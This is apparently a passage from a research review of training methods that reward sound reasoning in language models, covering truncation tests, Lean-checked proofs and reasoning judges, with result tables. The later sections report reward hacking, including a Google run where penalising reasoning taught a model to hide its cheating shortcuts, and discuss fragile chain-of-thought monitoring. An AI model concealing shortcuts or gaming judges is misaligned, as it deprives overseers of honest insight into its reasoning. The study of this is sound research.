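| Training | Nemotron 3 Nano, AIME 2026 | Qwen3-30B, AIME 2026 | Nemotron 3 Nano, programming | Qwen3-30B, programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.6% | 87.1% | 67.6% | 66.3% |
| GRPO, 16 rollouts | 91.5% | 89.0% | 70.9% | 70.8% |
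| GRPO, 128 rollouts | 91.9% | 87.5% | 70.6% | 74.1% |
| Double rollout | 95.4% | 90.0% | 70.7% | 72.1% |

The headline gain of 3.9 points over GRPO is little more than one problem, because AIME has 30 problems a year. The gain for Qwen3 is 1 point, and in programming the method beat ordinary GRPO on this test with only one of the two models. Qian and colleagues also picked the best checkpoint of every run by its test scores, which inflates the scores of all the trained models. Averaged over three years of AIME, the method is still ahead of GRPO for both models, by 3.0 points for Nemotron and 1.1 for Qwen3.

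Sampling eight continuations, each using about a tenth of the compute of a full response, plus the final answers, roughly doubles the compute spent on sampling. Faster learning offsets some of this, since in three of the four settings the method reached its best score after 16 to 30 steps, while GRPO needed about 45. The run with 128 rollouts used eight times as much compute per step as ordinary GRPO, so extra sampling alone doesn't explain the gains in mathematics.

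#### Why four options weaken the test

Suppose the model has found nothing useful by the 90% mark and simply guesses at the end. On a hard free-form problem nearly all eight continuations fail, and the rollout scores close to 0. With four options they succeed a quarter of the time. Here is what different chains of thought about the pregnant patient would earn on average:

| What the first 90% contains | Average of the continuations |
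|---|---|
| Nothing that bears on the choice | 0.25 |
| Two options ruled out on poor grounds | 0.50 |
| A guess already stated, and wrong | 0 |
| A guess already stated, and right | 1 |
| The false claim about kidneys, leading to D | 1 |
| Sound reasoning, with 5% slips | 0.95 |

Averaging leaves the expected reward of a blind guess at 0.25, but it makes luck matter less. A guesser now reaches half marks only 11% of the time, instead of scoring full marks 25% of the time. This helps any sound rollouts in the group stand out.

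If every rollout in the group guesses, the benefit disappears in GRPO. The scores vary around 0.25 with a standard deviation of 0.15, compared with 0.43 for single answers, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which scales these small differences back up. Almost every group would also produce an update, since the eight averaged scores are hardly ever all equal. Dr. GRPO, which omits this division, would keep the updates small. The fifth step of the procedure is also a problem, because on such a question the "successful continuation" that enters the training data is itself a lucky guess.

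The test fails when a chain of thought states its guess before the cut. The continuations repeat the letter, so a lucky guess earns 1, as it would with an answer-only check. Qian and colleagues saw a related effect in mathematics when they kept 99% of the reasoning. The kept part often already contained the answer, and the score on AIME 2026 dropped to 90.6%, slightly below ordinary GRPO. A model trained on multiple-choice questions may state its answer much earlier, as the Med-RLVR model did at the start of its reasoning.

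Cutting the reasoning earlier would catch some of these cases. Keeping only half of it still gave 94.8% on AIME 2026, although keeping a quarter or less made the model worse than it was before training. Eight continuations from the halfway point use about as much compute as four extra rollouts, instead of one. Using two continuations would reduce this, and two were enough for 94.6% with the 90% cut, but the paper does not test two continuations from the halfway point. If the guess is in the first sentence, no cut helps, and a developer would have to remove the stated answer from the text, or shuffle the options before the model continues, as ACRE does in its replay.

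### Proofs that a program can check

Some questions have an answer that follows strictly from stated premises. *VeriLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checks the reasoning on such questions with Lean, a language in which a program can verify every step of a proof.

One of their examples gives facts about a man called Elian. He appreciates culture, people who appreciate culture travel extensively, and people who travel extensively become experienced. He is sophisticated, but if he is experienced, he cannot both be sophisticated and lack refinement. He either lacks refinement or has good taste, and he cannot have both good and bad taste. The question is whether the statement "Elian has bad taste" is true, false or unknown, so a blind guess is right one time in three.

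The premises come with a Lean translation. The model writes three lines of reasoning before giving its answer. One argues that the statement is true, one argues that it is false, and one considers whether the premises leave it undecided. The first two can include proofs of their conclusions. Here the model can prove that the statement is false. Elian is experienced and sophisticated, so he doesn't lack refinement. He therefore has good taste, which means he doesn't have bad taste.

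The whole response earns a reward for the right answer and the right layout. Each line of reasoning also earns its own rewards, which affect only the words in that part:

- one for the right verdict on its own claim,
- one for a proof that Lean accepts (not available for "unknown"), and
- one for agreement between the verdict, the proof and the final answer.

If the model guesses "false" and submits a broken proof, it still gets the rewards for the answer and the verdict, but it loses the other two rewards in that part of the response.

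#### What the proofs leave out

An accepted proof shows that the conclusion follows from the Lean premises, but not that those premises match the meaning of the original text. As Chen, Zhang and colleagues point out, their checks also don't cover every sentence of the model's ordinary-language reasoning, so a model could write nonsense next to a valid proof.

The answer "unknown" has no proof to check. Two failed attempts don't establish that neither side is provable, because the model may just be bad at writing proofs. The only checks on a guess of "unknown" are therefore the answer key and the consistency check, as in ordinary training with a few extra rules.

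The results for Qwen3-8B on six sets of logic questions also show that checked proofs are only part of the improvement:

| Set-up | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original questions, no training | 80.70% |
| Lean translation added | 90.00% |
| Translation and GRPO with random rewards | 91.94% |
| Translation and GRPO with rewards for answer and layout | 92.70% |
| Translation and separate rewards for each line of reasoning | 93.67% |
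| The same, with up to three proof repairs at test time | 96.53% |

The translation improved accuracy the most. The separate rewards, including those for verdicts, consistency and proofs, added about one point, or roughly 16 of the 1,700 test questions. Training with random rewards came within a point of training with real ones, much as it did for other Qwen models in mathematics. Placing the rewards correctly mattered more, since accuracy fell to 90.76% when each line's reward applied to the whole response.

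The team kept only questions that Lean could process, and kept true and false ones only if a proof existed. The scores therefore don't measure performance on questions that are hard to translate into Lean. Translation is also the most work when applying the method to a new subject. In medicine, for example, someone would have to write premises stating which drugs are safe in mid-pregnancy and which reach the kidneys. If the premises included the false claim that nitrofurantoin cures kidney infections, Lean would accept a proof built on it.

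### Reasoning that only looks sound

Critics of using judges in training object that a model can learn to satisfy the judge instead of reasoning well, and the reward arithmetic supports them. Suppose two kinds of flawed reasoning each reach the right option half the time, and FAPO's judge always detects one and never the other. The detected kind earns −0.5 on average and the undetected kind earns 0, so training makes the undetected kind more common relative to the detected kind. A judge that misses few errors at first could therefore miss many more as training continues.

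Ding and colleagues saw similar behavior in a side experiment that rewarded a model for the proportion of steps that were correct before the first error. The model began to write only high-confidence steps, which left the judge little to mark wrong. Scores improved at first and then stalled.

They reply that FAPO offers less to exploit, because the judge gives a single verdict and a wrong answer earns −1 however good the argument sounds. The lower rate of false positives after training supports this, but it isn't independent evidence, because Qwen3-32B both measured that rate and labelled the judge's training data. Any error it overlooks would be missing from both the labels and the measured rate. Human reviewers read only 20 correct answers per model on each test. They found fewer with flawed reasoning after FAPO on all three tests, and on GPQA-Diamond the number fell from 10 to 7.

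Qian and colleagues give the same risk as a reason to avoid judges altogether. They reward continuations only for right answers, so polished wording doesn't help unless it leads to one. Style doesn't affect Lean's checks either, but Lean can be used in far fewer subjects.

#### When the penalty teaches concealment

Penalising what a model writes can also hide shortcuts without reducing them. Google found this in a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts had accidentally covered the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), says that words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start of the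 run to 36.4% at the end.

If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number left unmentioned rose from 11 to 46. In a comparable run where the reward no longer depended on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty is the likely cause. According to Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, the run with the penalty is an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

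That run is a close parallel, although its shortcuts were not guesses on multiple-choice questions and a judge of reasoning does more than punish confessions. A judge would reject the invented rollout that ruled out ampicillin because it "sounds old-fashioned". The model could then learn pharmacology, or it could pick D in the same way and write a textbook justification for it. The second rollout would pass, and every sentence in it might be true. On a new question, a model with this habit would justify whichever letter it happened to pick just as fluently.

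Concealment is also a problem beyond exam questions. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that developers can catch some misbehaviour by reading a model's reasoning, that this ability may be fragile, and that developers should consider how their training decisions affect it. A judge that rewards respectable reasoning puts training pressure on the text that this monitoring depends on.

As a compromise, the developer could have the model write a separate solution after its chain of thought and show the judge only the solution. The chain of thought could then be untidy or embarrassing without penalty, but the model would still have to give a sound argument. The solution might not reflect how the model chose its answer, so the developer would still need to check the chain of thought for guesses, using either people or a judge not used in training.

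Such audits, like the truncation test, depend on the model writing out its reasoning. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, reports that safety researchers see less visible reasoning from OpenAI's Astra. If a model works out an answer without writing the steps, a judge may mistake its knowledge for a guess, and eight continuations may all succeed because the model knows the answer.
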